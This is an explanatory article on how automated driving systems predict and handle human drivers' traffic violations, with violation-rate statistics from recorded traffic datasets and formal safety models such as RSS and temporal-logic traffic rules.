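# How self-driving cars predict and handle traffic violations by human drivers

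## What self-driving cars have to expect from human drivers

A self-driving car is a car run by an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that does all the driving within set conditions, such as a mapped part of a city in ordinary weather. Several American cities now have self-driving taxis with nobody at the wheel. These taxis share the streets with human drivers, who commit rule violations, meaning any departure from traffic law, however minor. Human drivers roll through stop signs, signal late or not at all, follow too closely, drive slightly over the speed limit and occasionally run red lights.

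To pull out, turn or merge safely, a self-driving car needs to predict what others on the road will do, which differs from what traffic law requires often enough to cause crashes. Engineers call the car whose decisions they are discussing the ego vehicle. The drivers, cyclists and pedestrians around it are the other road users.

### Perception, prediction and planning at one intersection

Developers usually divide driving software into three stages. In its safety report, Waymo (2020), the company that began as Google's self-driving car project, calls them perception, behaviour prediction and planner. The report illustrates these stages with a left turn at South Longmore Street and West Southern Avenue in Mesa, Arizona, where a flashing yellow arrow lets drivers turn after yielding to oncoming traffic. The self-driving car has to move out into the five-lane intersection and find a gap.

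Perception software uses data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) to detect and classify each object and estimate its speed, heading and acceleration. At the Mesa intersection, it might detect an oncoming sedan 60 m away, a motorcycle behind the sedan, a pedestrian near the far crosswalk and a yellow arrow.

The prediction software forecasts what each of them will do next. The sedan may continue at the same speed, slow down to turn right, or speed up to beat the light, so the software produces several possible paths for it. The planning software then chooses the self-driving car's path and speed. The car can turn ahead of the sedan, or wait and go behind the motorcycle. The cycle repeats continually as the scene changes.

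An error in one stage passes to the next. If the forecast wrongly predicts that the sedan will slow down, the planner may choose the best of its options and still put the car in front of the sedan.

The boundaries between perception, prediction and planning have blurred since 2020. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one large learned model that fuses the sensor data, predicts other road users' behaviour and generates the car's path. A separate onboard layer then checks that path before the car follows it. The system still has to do all three jobs, and a wrong forecast of a human driver is just as harmful whether it comes from a separate module or part of a larger network.

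### Small habits and gross violations

Violations by human drivers fall roughly into two groups. The first consists of habits such as rolling stops, failing to signal, slight speeding and short following gaps, which most drivers have some of and which usually cause no harm. The second consists of rare violations that can kill people, such as running a red light well after it has changed or driving the wrong way down a street.

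Rolling stops can mislead software in two ways. If it assumes another driver is yielding only after a full stop, the ego vehicle may get stuck waiting. This happened in 2009 to a Google test car at a four-way stop, where every driver must stop and then take turns. The human drivers kept inching forward and the car could not get through, according to The Irish Times' *Crashes not the fault of the driverless car, says Google*, a New York Times story from 2015. If the software instead treats slowing as yielding, the ego vehicle can pull out into the path of a driver who slows to walking pace and then carries on.

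Turn signals are evidence of what a driver intends, so a driver who doesn't signal is harder to predict. When an oncoming driver turns right without signalling, the self-driving car only misses a gap it could have used. An unsignalled lane change is more serious because the car loses seconds it could have used to make room.

A human driver who follows a self-driving car too closely may hit it when it brakes. If two cars travel at the same speed and brake equally hard, the one behind avoids a collision only if its gap, measured in seconds, is longer than its driver's reaction time. A gap of half a second is too short. Metzger (2026), in *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*, reported a crash of this type. By Waymo's account, its car was yielding to a pedestrian when a human driver ran into the back of it, and police cited that driver for following too closely.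 Assigning fault after a crash doesn't protect the people in the car in front, so a self-driving car also has to predict what the driver behind it will do.

Gross violations mislead prediction models for a different reason, which is that a forecast of lawful driving is nearly always right. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025), a survey of how researchers build law into driving software, notes that many traditional prediction models implicitly assume that drivers obey the law. A physics-based model may predict that a car will slow for a red light because lawful drivers do. A model trained on recorded driving makes the same prediction because nearly everyone in the recordings stopped.

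Learning from data should help much more with habitual violations, such as speeding, than with gross ones, such as driving the wrong way. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) found that speeding is common in Waymo's own recordings, so a model trained on recorded traffic gets many examples of it. Wrong-way drivers appear very rarely in the training data. A learned model also may not represent the rule that a driver is breaking. *Driving, Fast or Slow?* (2026) says that current predictors largely do not take traffic rules into account. It proposes adding the rules explicitly, with a learned confidence rating that reduces their influence on the forecast when a driver is not complying.

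Red-light running usually follows a pattern, which makes it somewhat easier to prepare for. *Safety Challenges for Autonomous Vehicles in the Absence of Connectivity* (2020) assumes that violations come shortly after the light changes, when a driver tries to get through at the end of the yellow. The violator can then meet a car that arrives just as its own light turns green and drives through without slowing, or a car that was waiting at the line and pulls away on the green. The waiting car is slower and has more time to detect the violator. The paper leaves out violations late in the red phase because it considers them rare and a sign of malicious intent.

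Self-driving cars still encounter rare violations. On 3 November 2023, a driver fleeing the California Highway Patrol ran a red light in San Francisco and struck a driverless Waymo and the car beside it, both of which had entered on green, according to The Machine Record's *A car fleeing a California Highway Patrol pursuit ran a red light*. The other car was hit too, which suggests that trusting the green light was at least ordinary. In September 2026, an SUV in Los Angeles crossed three lanes and drove toward a Waymo against the direction of traffic. According to Waymo's report to the regulator, reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, the robotaxi was already slowing to yield when the SUV hit it head-on, so a self-driving car can recognise a violation in time to react and still be unable to avoid a crash.

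### What seven miles an hour does to a left turn

Even small violations can be dangerous. In the left-turn example, suppose the limit is 35 mph (56 km/h), the oncoming sedan is 60 m from the point where the two paths cross, and the ego vehicle needs 3.0 seconds to clear that point.

At 35 mph the sedan covers 15.6 m each second and arrives after 60 / 15.6 = 3.8 seconds. At 42 mph (68 km/h) it covers 18.8 m each second and arrives after 3.2 seconds. If the turn was planned on the assumption that the sedan would drive at the speed limit, there is about 0.6 seconds less time than expected. On these assumptions, that reduces the margin from 0.8 seconds to 0.2.

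The sedan's driver also has less chance of avoiding a crash. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car going 20 percent faster needs 44 percent more distance to brake to a stop. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and hard braking at 7 m/s², the driver needs about 41 m to stop from 35 mph and about 53 m from 42 mph. Both distances are under 60 m, but the second leaves only about 7 m to spare.

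The ego vehicle doesn't have to guess the sedan's speed, because its sensors measure it. Waymo's software starts its predictions from each object's current speed, according to the company's 2020 report. But a car hidden behind a truck or below the crest of a hill has no measured speed, so the software must assume one. Drivers also accelerate after the measurement, often because the light is about to change. The speed limit is a poor guess in both cases. Waymo's engineers address this partly in simulation. They take a real turn like the one in Mesa, vary the speed of the oncoming cars and the timing of the lights across thousands of versions, and check that the car still finds a safe gap.

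### Local customs, as reported in 2017

How people break traffic rules also depends on where they are. Krisher (2017) reported in *What's holding back self-driving cars?*, an Associated Press story from when developers were still testing with safety drivers, that Americans routinely drove 10 to 15 mph over the limit. At those speeds, the sedan in the example above would reach the crossing point after 2.7 to 3.0 seconds, before the ego vehicle had safely cleared it.

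Krisher also described driving customs that are not written into law. In Los Angeles and elsewhere, drivers made the "California Stop", rolling through a stop sign when no traffic was crossing. In Pittsburgh, when a light turned green, courteous drivers let one oncoming car turn left in front of them. Near Ann Arbor, Michigan, rush-hour drivers regularly crossed a double yellow line to queue for a freeway ramp. Raj Rajkumar, who led self-driving research at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, called the list of such cases endless.

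The "Pittsburgh Left" is an unusual violation because it depends on cooperation. The driver turning left as the light turns green expects the oncoming driver to hold back, so a self-driving car that sets off promptly may cause a crash. Carnegie Mellon had its cars wait at least a second for the intersection to clear. The pause also gives some protection from drivers running the end of a yellow, but it delays the car at every green light and may irritate drivers behind it.

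By December 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles without a driver in five American cities, among human drivers who still broke traffic rules. Part of Krisher's report is therefore out of date, since experts had told him it would take many years before robotaxis could mix with human drivers on most streets.

### Why engineers treat violations as a core requirement

Developers have mostly worked on traffic violations alongside lawful traffic, rather than leaving them for later as unusual events, because a self-driving car cannot choose which drivers it meets. It will also meet human drivers for decades, since cars last for many years and people will go on driving them. IEEE Spectrum described a simulation by Kurt Dresner and Peter Stone at the University of Texas at Austin in which connected self-driving cars stream through a large intersection without stop signs, but the scheme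 works only as long as no human drives into it.

A large fleet also encounters rare events regularly. If a car encounters a certain kind of gross violation once in a million miles, most human drivers will never see it, but a fleet that has driven 100 million miles will have seen it about a hundred times.

Waymo's tests include traffic violations by other drivers. Its 2020 list of crash scenarios included other vehicles running red lights and stop signs, and Waymo (2022) built a set of collision-avoidance tests around hazards that other road users create. Waymo (2026) also simulates events too rare to collect on the road. For example, its simulator can turn a recorded drive into one in which a vehicle approaches in the wrong direction.

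Developers don't prepare self-driving cars for everything that is physically possible, because any oncoming car could swerve across the line at any moment and a car that allowed for this could never set off. The usual standard is reasonably foreseeable behaviour, meaning what another road user might plausibly do. Some violations will fall outside this standard however it is defined. Waymo's 2020 report uses that wording for its tests, and laws and technical standards use similar language. Formal models are attempts to define the standard mathematically.

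### Trust and caution

A self-driving car that relies too much on other drivers to follow the rules turns into gaps that are about to close, while one that expects too many violations hesitates, blocks traffic, or brakes for violations that do not happen, which engineers call false alarms.

Google's early cars erred towards caution. During a 2015 test drive with New York Times journalists, one detected an oncoming vehicle approaching a red light too fast and jerked to the right to avoid it. The other driver stopped well in time. In the same year, a motorcycle officer in Mountain View pulled over a Google car for going 24 mph in a busy 35 mph zone with traffic backed up behind it, according to Insurance Journal's *Driverless Car Accidents Pile Up As They Obey Laws* (2015). Fortune (2015) counted 12 rear-end collisions by human drivers among the 16 minor accidents involving Google's cars, and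 suggested excessive caution as a possible cause. This is only suggestive, because cars that stop often in city traffic get hit from behind whoever is driving.

Better evidence comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle safety regulator. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024) closed an investigation into Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, and found that its cars had contributed to 10 crashes involving hard braking. The recall notice listed wrong predictions about closely following vehicles as one cause. The investigators also had data on 7,632 hard-braking events, but this is not a count of false alarms, because they selected events by how sharply the car slowed, whether or not it had good reason to. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) says that cars from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, contributed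 to four collisions. Zoox conceded in its recall that the software may have "reacted over-cautiously". According to Zoox's chronology of one collision, a motorcycle riding between lanes came up fast from behind, the software wrongly predicted a collision, and the car braked so hard that the motorcycle hit it.

A simple calculation shows why it is hard to decide when a self-driving car should brake for a possible violation. Let p be the probability that another driver is about to commit a violation that would cause a crash, C the harm of the crash, and B the harm done by braking hard. If braking would prevent the crash, it is worth doing when p × C is greater than B, that is, when p exceeds B / C. If a crash is 10,000 times as bad as a needless hard stop, the car should brake when p exceeds one in 10,000, and nearly all of its hard stops may be false alarms even if every one was the right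 decision. But B is not fixed. If a motorcycle is following too closely, which is itself a violation, a hard stop may cause a crash, so p must be much higher to justify braking.

Commercial pressure pushes towards more trust in human drivers. In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), Chris Ludwick, a Waymo product director, said the company had been making its cars "confidently assertive". He said passive cars disrupt traffic and that the change was necessary to expand in San Francisco.

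How far a self-driving car should trust other drivers has to be judged against some standard, and Waymo favours a careful and competent human driver. With researchers at TU Delft in the Netherlands, Waymo (2026) has built a computer model of such a driver, which updates its estimate of what others intend as a situation unfolds and chooses whether to brake, swerve or do both. Earlier models mostly covered last-second reactions, but this one can also slow down early when another driver's intentions are unclear, as a good human driver would. Waymo has an interest in the result because it designed the standard for its own cars, although it has released the research code under an academic licence so that others can run it.

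## How often drivers break the rules, measured from recorded traffic

A self-driving car deciding whether to brake hard to avoid a possible crash needs an estimate of how likely the other driver is to break a rule. Researchers get these estimates by counting violations in recordings of ordinary traffic. Some use trajectory datasets, which track road users' positions and speeds over time using footage from drones, poles or cars. Others film stop signs from the roadside or put recorders in volunteers' cars. The share of drivers they find breaking a rule ranges from about one percent to three quarters, and much of that variation comes from what each team counted.

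### Turning a paragraph of law into a formula

Software can't check recorded traffic against road law as written. For example, section 4(1) of the German road traffic regulations (StVO) requires drivers to stay far enough behind the car ahead to stop safely even if it brakes suddenly, but the section gives no distance in metres or reaction time and applies only "as a rule".

*Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2020), by Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich, translates this section and eight other motorway rules into temporal logic, a notation for statements about what is true at which times. The team started by collecting the StVO, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic (a treaty that many countries base their traffic codes on), court decisions and a legal commentary. They restated each rule in precise everyday language so that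 lawyers could check it. Then they listed the yes-or-no statements that the rule needs, such as "these two vehicles are in the same lane", and joined them into a formula.

The everyday version of the safe-distance rule has an exception. When another car cuts in, the gap shrinks through no fault of the driver behind, who needs a little time to open it again. The team allowed three seconds, a value they chose themselves. The formula reads:

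G ( same lane ∧ in front ∧ ¬O[0, 3 s] ( cut-in ∧ P ¬cut-in ) ⇒ safe distance )

The formula means that, at every moment of the recording, a driver must keep the safe distance from a car ahead in the same lane unless that car began to cut in during the last three seconds. G means "at every moment of the recording", the arrow means "implies", ¬ means "not", and O[0, 3 s] means "at some time in the last three seconds". "P ¬cut-in" means that the other car was not cutting in a moment earlier, so "cut-in ∧ P ¬cut-in" is true only at the instant a cut-in begins.

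Each statement inside the formula needs a definition of its own. A car is cutting in, for instance, when it straddles two lanes, one of them the other driver's, and points towards that driver's lane. The safe distance is

d = v² / 2a − u² / 2b + v × t

where v is the speed of the car behind, a is how hard it can brake, u and b are the same quantities for the car in front, and t is the reaction time of whoever drives the car behind. The first two terms are the two braking distances, and the last is how far the car behind travels before its brakes come on. Maierhofer and colleagues set a to 10 m/s², b to 10.5 m/s² and t to 0.3 seconds. For two cars at 120 km/h the required gap comes to about 13 m.

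Suppose a car cuts in 8 m ahead at that speed. For the first three seconds, the condition before the arrow is false, so the formula holds whatever the gap. After that, the driver behind breaks the rule unless the gap has grown to 13 m. The driver can gain those 5 m in three seconds by easing off slightly.

In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) expressed traffic rules in linear temporal logic, which can represent the order of events but not time limits such as "within three seconds". They found parts of Germany's traffic code, the StVO, too vague or inconsistent to formalize directly. The StVO lets a driver overtake only at a "substantially higher" speed, so they took a figure of 10 km/h from a court ruling about lorries and applied it to cars. The StVO also relaxes several rules in dense traffic without defining how dense it must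 be. Its rule that traffic on the main carriageway has priority contradicts its rule that drivers must merge in turn where a lane ends, and it doesn't specify which rule takes precedence.

Manas and colleagues list later work that adds formulas for intersections. *TR2MTL* (2024) proposes using a large language model to translate rules into formulas, and presents a dataset that pairs the original legal wording of German and Vienna Convention rules with formulas. Whether a person or a model writes it, each formula is one interpretation of the law. The counts below measure violations of these formulas, and a court might judge some of them differently.

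### Counting vehicles and counting moments

Maierhofer and colleagues tested their formulas on more than 2,500 vehicles, nearly all from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. Each vehicle was in view for several seconds, and the software checked each one as if it were the ego vehicle. It found that 62.92 percent kept the safe distance throughout, 77.92 percent kept to the speed limit, and 36.56 percent kept every rule. All of them obeyed the rules against stopping and reversing, but no vehicle in these recordings stopped or reversed, so those figures are only a check that the formulas don't raise false alarms.

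The shares of vehicles that broke each rule add up to 65.3 percent, and 63.4 percent broke at least one, so at most 1.9 percent broke more than one. The drivers who followed too closely and those who sped were mostly different people, perhaps because a car stuck close behind another cannot go faster than the car ahead.

The 37 percent who followed too closely did so by a lenient standard. The formula uses a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, which the team chose with automated cars in mind. At 120 km/h, a car covers 13 m in 0.4 seconds, so a gap of that length is too short for a human driver. With a human reaction time in the formula, more drivers would have been in violation. But the formula also counts some drivers who are closing in only to overtake. A driver doing 130 km/h who comes up behind a lorry at 85 km/h needs a gap of about 50 m because the speeds differ so much, so she breaks the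 rule if she closes to 30 m before pulling out.

In *Predictive Monitoring of Traffic Rules* (2021), Gressenbuch and Althoff applied the same rules, with one change, to all of highD, which has 110,000 trajectories from six stretches of motorway. They counted 0.2-second time steps instead of vehicles, and found that drivers broke the safe-distance rule in 11.47 percent of time steps and exceeded the speed limit in 36.65 percent. They then used robustness, a number for how far a driver is from breaking a rule, to predict violations.

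Figures of 37 percent of vehicles and 11 percent of time steps can describe much the same driving. If ten cars are each in view for ten seconds, and four of them follow too closely for three seconds each, then 40 percent of the cars broke the rule, but violations take up only 12 of the 100 seconds of driving. The share of vehicles also grows with the length of the recording, because every extra second gives a driver another chance to break the rule, while the share of time steps doesn't systematically rise.

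Both numbers are useful to a self-driving car. The share of time steps is roughly the chance that the driver behind the car is too close right now, and the share of vehicles is closer to the chance that this driver will get too close at some point while the two travel together.

The speeding figures don't fit this explanation. About 22 percent of vehicles broke the limit in the 2020 sample, but speeding accounts for almost 37 percent of the time steps in the 2021 sample. For the same traffic to produce both numbers, speeders would have to stay in the drone's view twice as long as everyone else, but fast cars leave it sooner. A lorry doing 85 km/h is over its 80 km/h limit and still crosses the view slowly, but the difference is too small to close the gap. The 2,500 vehicles probably came from stretches or hours with less speeding than the dataset as a whole. Neither figure is a reliable estimate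 for German drivers in general.

Gressenbuch and Althoff changed only one rule, the ban on braking without reason. About 5 percent of vehicles broke it in the 2020 count, while in the 2021 count it was broken in 0.02 percent of time steps. Part of that drop comes from counting time steps instead of vehicles, and part comes from the rewritten rule. The original compared the two cars' accelerations, so a driver who lifted off the accelerator while the car ahead was pulling away could count as braking without reason. The new version always permits gentle braking.

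### One lane change in four

Esterle and colleagues replayed recordings of dense traffic at a merge in Germany and a motorway merge in China, taken from the INTERACTION dataset. They assumed a reaction time of one second and applied the German rules at both sites. Drivers followed the car ahead too closely about 8 percent of the time at the German site and about 4 percent at the Chinese site. About 1 percent of vehicles failed to merge in turn at the German site, and more than 2 percent did at the Chinese site.

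At both sites, about a quarter of lane changes left too little room for the vehicle behind in the new lane. These lane changes make up almost none of the total recording, because the formula treats each one as a single instant. The share of lane changes is the relevant figure for a car in the next lane, because once it has noticed a neighbour moving over, it has to judge whether that neighbour has left enough room.

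The counts also helped the researchers find mistakes in their definitions. They point out that a violation rate close to 100 percent would probably mean an error in the formula.

### The same street under three rules

Results from American data differ, partly because the rule is different. In *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior*, Daniel Bogdoll and colleagues at the FZI research centre in Karlsruhe analysed the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which has 103,354 clips of 20 seconds each from six cities. They measured following distance against the three-second rule, a common recommendation in the United States. Just over half of the drivers kept the full distance, and almost 80 percent kept at least three quarters of it.

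The table shows the gap each rule requires when both cars travel at the same speed. The first two rows use Maierhofer's braking figures.

| Rule | Gap at 56 km/h (35 mph) | Gap at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Braking formula, reaction time 0.3 s | 5 m | 13 m |
| Braking formula, reaction time 1 s | 16 m | 36 m |
| Three-second rule | 47 m | 100 m |

A driver 20 m behind another at 35 mph passes the first two tests and fails the third badly. So the American result, in which nearly half the drivers fell short, is not evidence that Americans follow more closely than Germans. Esterle and colleagues saw the same effect on a smaller scale. They found far more violations than an earlier study and attributed the difference to their including a reaction time, which the earlier study left out.

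The Karlsruhe team scored speeding by dividing the speed limit by the driver's speed, with anyone at or under the limit scoring 1. Drivers kept to the limit more than 60 percent of the time, and almost all the other scores were above 0.75. The paper describes this as going no more than 25 percent over the limit, but by its formula a score of 0.75 means 33 percent over, or about 47 mph in a 35 mph zone.

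The team also left out every vehicle travelling below 80 percent of the speed limit, to exclude parked cars and queues. Suppose that of 100 vehicles, 40 are standing in a queue and 60 are moving freely, and that 24 of those 60 are speeding. The speeding rate is 40 percent with the filter and 24 percent without it. The filter makes sense for estimating how fast an oncoming car in free-flowing traffic is likely to be going, which a self-driving car needs to know before a left turn, but not for estimating what share of all vehicles on a street are speeding at a given time.

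### When the sensor breaks the rule

In *Traffic and Safety Rule Compliance of Humans in Diverse Driving Situations*, Kurenkov, Marvi and colleagues (2024) compared four datasets, three recorded by sensors on cars (Lyft, nuPlan and Argoverse 2) and one by drones (DeepUrban). They counted any speed above 14 m/s (about 50 km/h or 31 mph) as speeding. By that test, the share of speeders in the main part of each dataset was 1.3 percent in nuPlan, 3.0 percent in DeepUrban, 4.5 percent in Lyft and 6.3 percent in Argoverse 2.

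These rates are much lower than the other speeding rates and hard to use, because a flat threshold ignores the posted limit. It counts a driver doing 35 mph in a 35 mph zone as speeding, but not a driver doing 30 mph in a 20 mph zone. The percentages probably depend more on how many fast roads each dataset covers than on how its drivers behave.

Some of the extreme driving in these datasets is probably measurement noise. Some vehicles in the Lyft data reach almost 100 m/s (360 km/h). In Argoverse 2, 11.7 percent of tracked road users accelerate or brake harder than 6 m/s², which for a car is close to an emergency stop. In Lyft 9.6 percent do, and in the drone data 0.00 percent do. Real driving isn't believably that different between the recorded places. The likelier cause is jitter in the measured positions, which produces large false accelerations when software computes speed from them.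 Lyft also contains vehicles more than 3 m over a solid line, probably because the software got their direction or size wrong.

The Waymo data has a milder form of this problem. The Karlsruhe team found a small cluster of drivers who seemed to leave almost no gap, and traced it to cases where the detection software had placed two vehicles partly on top of each other.

Training a prediction model on such recordings without cleaning them teaches it violations that nobody committed. Kurenkov and colleagues recommend filtering for that reason, and also to remove real behaviour that a car shouldn't learn from. But a crude filter that removes every extreme value will also remove the rare cases where a driver really did brake that hard.

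Trajectory datasets have gaps that cleaning can't fill. Kurenkov's team converted all four datasets into a common format that records each road user's position, speed, size and type, but not whether a turn signal was on. Esterle and colleagues left signalling out of their rules. Rolling stops are hard to identify because telling a stationary car from one creeping past a sign at walking pace takes accurate speeds near zero, where jitter in the positions causes the most error. For stop signs, turn signals and red lights, the better evidence comes from people observing traffic in person.

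### Stop signs

The newest count is Bicycle Colorado's *Driver Behavior Study Exposes Violations* (2026). Bicycle Colorado, an advocacy group for cyclists, worked with Obvio, which makes AI traffic cameras, to film 196 intersections in 25 Colorado communities for 30 minutes each. At the stop signs, 44.5 percent of vehicles did not stop properly, but neither this account nor the group's longer one, *Driver Behavior Study*, defines a proper stop. According to the longer account, there were 37 stop-sign sites, and the group picked places where residents had raised safety concerns. The figure needs some caution because both organisations were arguing for more automated enforcement, which Obvio sells.

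For the Federal Highway Administration's *Evaluating the Relationship Between the Driver and the Roadway* (2024), Iowa State University researchers used recordings from volunteers' own cars at rural intersections in six American states. They defined a full stop as a speed of about zero, a rolling stop as clear braking to below about 5 mph, and anything faster as no stop. *Strategy and safety at stop intersections in older adults* uses the same cutoffs.

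*Glucose Control, Sleep, Obesity, and Real-World Driver Safety at Stop Intersections* (2022), a study of how type 1 diabetes affects driving, also used in-car recordings. It included only approaches where no other vehicle or pedestrian influenced the driver. The last count in the table comes from NBC Connecticut's *Reckless on our Roads*, for which journalists filmed five intersections for a total of five hours.

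| Study | Sample | Full stop | Rolling stop | No stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle Colorado | 37 stop-sign sites | 55.5% | 44.5%, rolling and no stop together | |
| Federal Highway Administration | 111 rural approaches | 25% | 44% | 32% |
| *Glucose Control, Sleep, Obesity, and Real-World Driver Safety at Stop Intersections* | 3,004 approaches with no other traffic | 38% | 50% | 12% |
| NBC Connecticut | over 2,300 vehicles | 24% | 71% | 5.5% |

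In three of the four studies, most drivers did not come to a full stop. Colorado is the exception, though its sites were, if anything, likely to be worse than average. The cameras may have recorded very slow rolls as stops, or the sites may have been busy enough that many drivers had to stop for someone. The 111 rural approaches are a small sample from intersections where the volunteers had already had a crash or a near-crash. In a larger sample of 1,073 approaches to two-way stops, where only the minor road has signs, drivers did not stop on 243, or 23 percent.

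Drivers are more likely to stop when another vehicle is nearby, so counts made without other traffic overstate the risk to an approaching self-driving car. In the Federal Highway Administration's statistical model, the odds that a driver would not stop fell by a little more than half when a vehicle was on the major road within three seconds of the driver's arrival. If a driver has a 30 percent chance of not stopping at an empty intersection, that reduces the chance to about 16 percent, which would still be a high rate for a self-driving car to ignore.

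In the same model, the driver mattered far more than the intersection. After allowing for the road, the time of day and the traffic, a driver one standard deviation worse than average had about seven times the average driver's odds of not stopping, while the corresponding factor for the intersection was about two. A self-driving car can't know which sort of driver is coming, so an intersection's average rate is only a rough starting point, and the car has to learn the rest from how the other car moves. For instance, drivers who approached at more than 5 mph over the limit had twice the odds of not stopping.

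Violation rates also vary with time and weather. Drivers at the two-way stops were less likely to stop at night than at dawn or dusk. In *Common Traffic Violations of Bus Drivers in Urban China*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2015) observed bus drivers on 32 routes in Changsha. They found a 20.2 percent rate of illegal stopping at bus stations, with lower rates at weekends and on sunny days.

### Turn signals

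In *Turn Signal Usage Rate Results* (2012), the largest count of turn signal use, observers recorded whether 12,000 vehicles signalled when turning or changing lanes. Drivers signalled for about 75 percent of turns and 51 percent of lane changes. The result is more trustworthy because the drivers didn't know anyone was counting, but it doesn't distinguish drivers who signalled well before a lane change, which gives others warning, from those who signalled halfway through, which doesn't. Baumann (2023), a study of lane changes on highways around Gothenburg, Sweden, cites past research showing that drivers don't always signal before they begin to move over.

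Drivers seem to signal least often in the situations where a warning would be most useful. NHTSA analysed 135 lane changes that ended in a near-crash or, in three cases, a crash. They came from a study that recorded 241 people driving in and around Washington, DC, for about a year. Drivers signalled in 85 percent of the planned changes to the left but in only 24 percent of the unplanned ones. The researchers selected events that went wrong, when neighbouring cars most need a warning, so these percentages don't describe everyday lane changes.

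With signal use this low, an unlit turn signal is weak evidence that a car will stay in its lane. Suppose 5 percent of the cars beside a self-driving car will move over in the next few seconds, 51 percent of those signal first, and nobody signals by mistake. About 2.5 percent of the cars with no signal on will still move over, which is half the rate for all the cars.

### Red lights and speed on the approach

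Bicycle Colorado measured a red-light violation rate of 1.7 percent across 82 sites with traffic lights. This is low compared with the stop-sign results, partly because most drivers arrive on green or behind a stopped car and so can't run the light. The rate must be higher among drivers who reach the line first just as the light changes. The published figures also don't separate drivers who cross half a second late from those who cross ten seconds late, although a car waiting to set off needs to react quite differently to each.

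The same study counted any speed above the posted limit as speeding, and CBS News reported a rate of 18 percent. That rate must apply to only some of the 49,242 vehicles recorded, probably those at sites where the cameras measured speed. Eighteen percent of all the vehicles would be nearly 8,900 speeders, but the cameras recorded only 7,867 violations of every kind.

In the rural recordings, drivers exceeded the limit at some point in the last 600 m before the intersection on 873 of the 1,073 approaches to two-way stops (81 percent), and went more than 10 mph over it on 189 (18 percent). The first figure is so high because a single moment above the limit is enough, as in the motorway counts by vehicle. The second is more worrying for a car waiting to cross, because faster vehicles need more distance to brake.

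### Violations too rare to count

Recordings of this kind can't give a rate for the most serious violations. None of the 2,500 vehicles in the first motorway study made a U-turn or reversed. But if one vehicle in 830 did so, a random sample of that size would still contain none about one time in twenty. The study can therefore rule out only rates higher than one in 830, and even that rate would mean several such vehicles an hour on a busy motorway.

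Even a large dataset of recorded traffic is likely to miss rare violations. According to the overview by Kurenkov and colleagues, the drone datasets highD and INTERACTION each contain about 16 hours of recordings, and the largest dataset listed, recorded from cars, contains 1,667 hours. At an average of 20 mph, a car would cover about 33,000 miles in that time. A violation that a car encounters once in a million miles would have about a 3 percent chance of appearing in the recordings.

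## Formal models of what a car may assume about others

Developers can't learn from recorded traffic how often the rarest violations happen, so they have to decide in advance which ones a self-driving car must be ready for. One way to decide is to use a formal model, which defines mathematically what the car may assume about other road users. The model's designers then prove that the car will not cause a crash while those assumptions hold. Two of the best-known models are Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, and set-based prediction, from the Technical University of Munich. Both are compromises between assuming that everybody obeys the law and preparing for anything physically possible.

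### Full compliance and worst-case physics

A car that assumes everyone obeys traffic law drives through a green light at normal speed, because it expects crossing drivers to stop at their red light. Nearly all of them do, but the car has no defence against one who doesn't. The assumption can also fail when nobody is driving recklessly. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), which introduced RSS, describes a car that gets stuck in an intersection and is still there when its light turns red. Drivers who now have a green light still have to brake for the stuck car if they have room.

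The opposite policy is to prepare for every physically possible movement. Suppose the ego vehicle is driving at 15 m/s (34 mph) towards a side street where a car is waiting 5 m from its path. If the waiting car accelerates at 3 m/s², it could be in that path within 1.8 seconds. An ego vehicle 27 m away would arrive at the same moment, but it needs 36 m to stop, assuming it takes half a second to react and brakes at 4 m/s². To rule out a collision, it would have to slow down for every car waiting at a side street.

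On a motorway, a car surrounded by others can't prevent one of them from steering into it, even by slowing down. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a car could avoid such positions only by staying in the parking lot.

They also argued against relying on test mileage. Their target was one fatality per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of the rate they estimated for human drivers. Showing statistically that a car met this target would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and any change to the planning software would restart the count. They instead wanted a model that engineers could prove safe.

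### The following distance in RSS

RSS is a mathematical version of the duty of care, the principle in tort law that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. A driver can't allow for everything others might do, so she makes reasonable assumptions about the worst they will do. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reduced these to five rules:

1. Don't run into the car ahead.
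2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Right of way is given, not taken.
4. Take care where you can't see far.
5. Avoid any crash that you can avoid without causing another.

For the first rule, they worked out how much room a car needs if the one ahead brakes suddenly. The minimum gap is

d = v × t + ½ × a × t² + (v + a × t)² / 2b − u² / 2c

where v is the speed of the ego vehicle, u the speed of the car ahead and t the ego vehicle's response time. The other three letters are assumptions about acceleration: a is the hardest the ego vehicle might be speeding up when the car ahead brakes, b is the braking it can always achieve, and c is the hardest braking it expects from the car ahead. If d comes out negative, the required gap is zero.

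Suppose two cars are travelling at 15 m/s, with t = 0.5 seconds, a = 3, b = 4 and c = 8 m/s². The ego vehicle covers 7.5 m before it responds (v × t), plus 0.4 m because it may have been accelerating (½ × a × t²). By then it is travelling at 16.5 m/s and needs another 34.0 m to brake to a stop. The formula subtracts the 14.1 m that the car ahead travels while stopping, which leaves a gap of 27.8 m, or 1.9 seconds.

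The safe-distance formula that Maierhofer and colleagues applied to German motorways has the same structure but gives only 5 m at this speed, because they used a shorter reaction time and assumed that both cars brake almost equally hard. Here, the car ahead is assumed to brake twice as hard as the ego vehicle.

| Change to the example | Required gap | Gap in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8 m | 1.9 |
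| Car ahead may brake at 10 m/s² | 30.7 m | 2.0 |
| Car ahead may stop instantly | 41.9 m | 2.8 |
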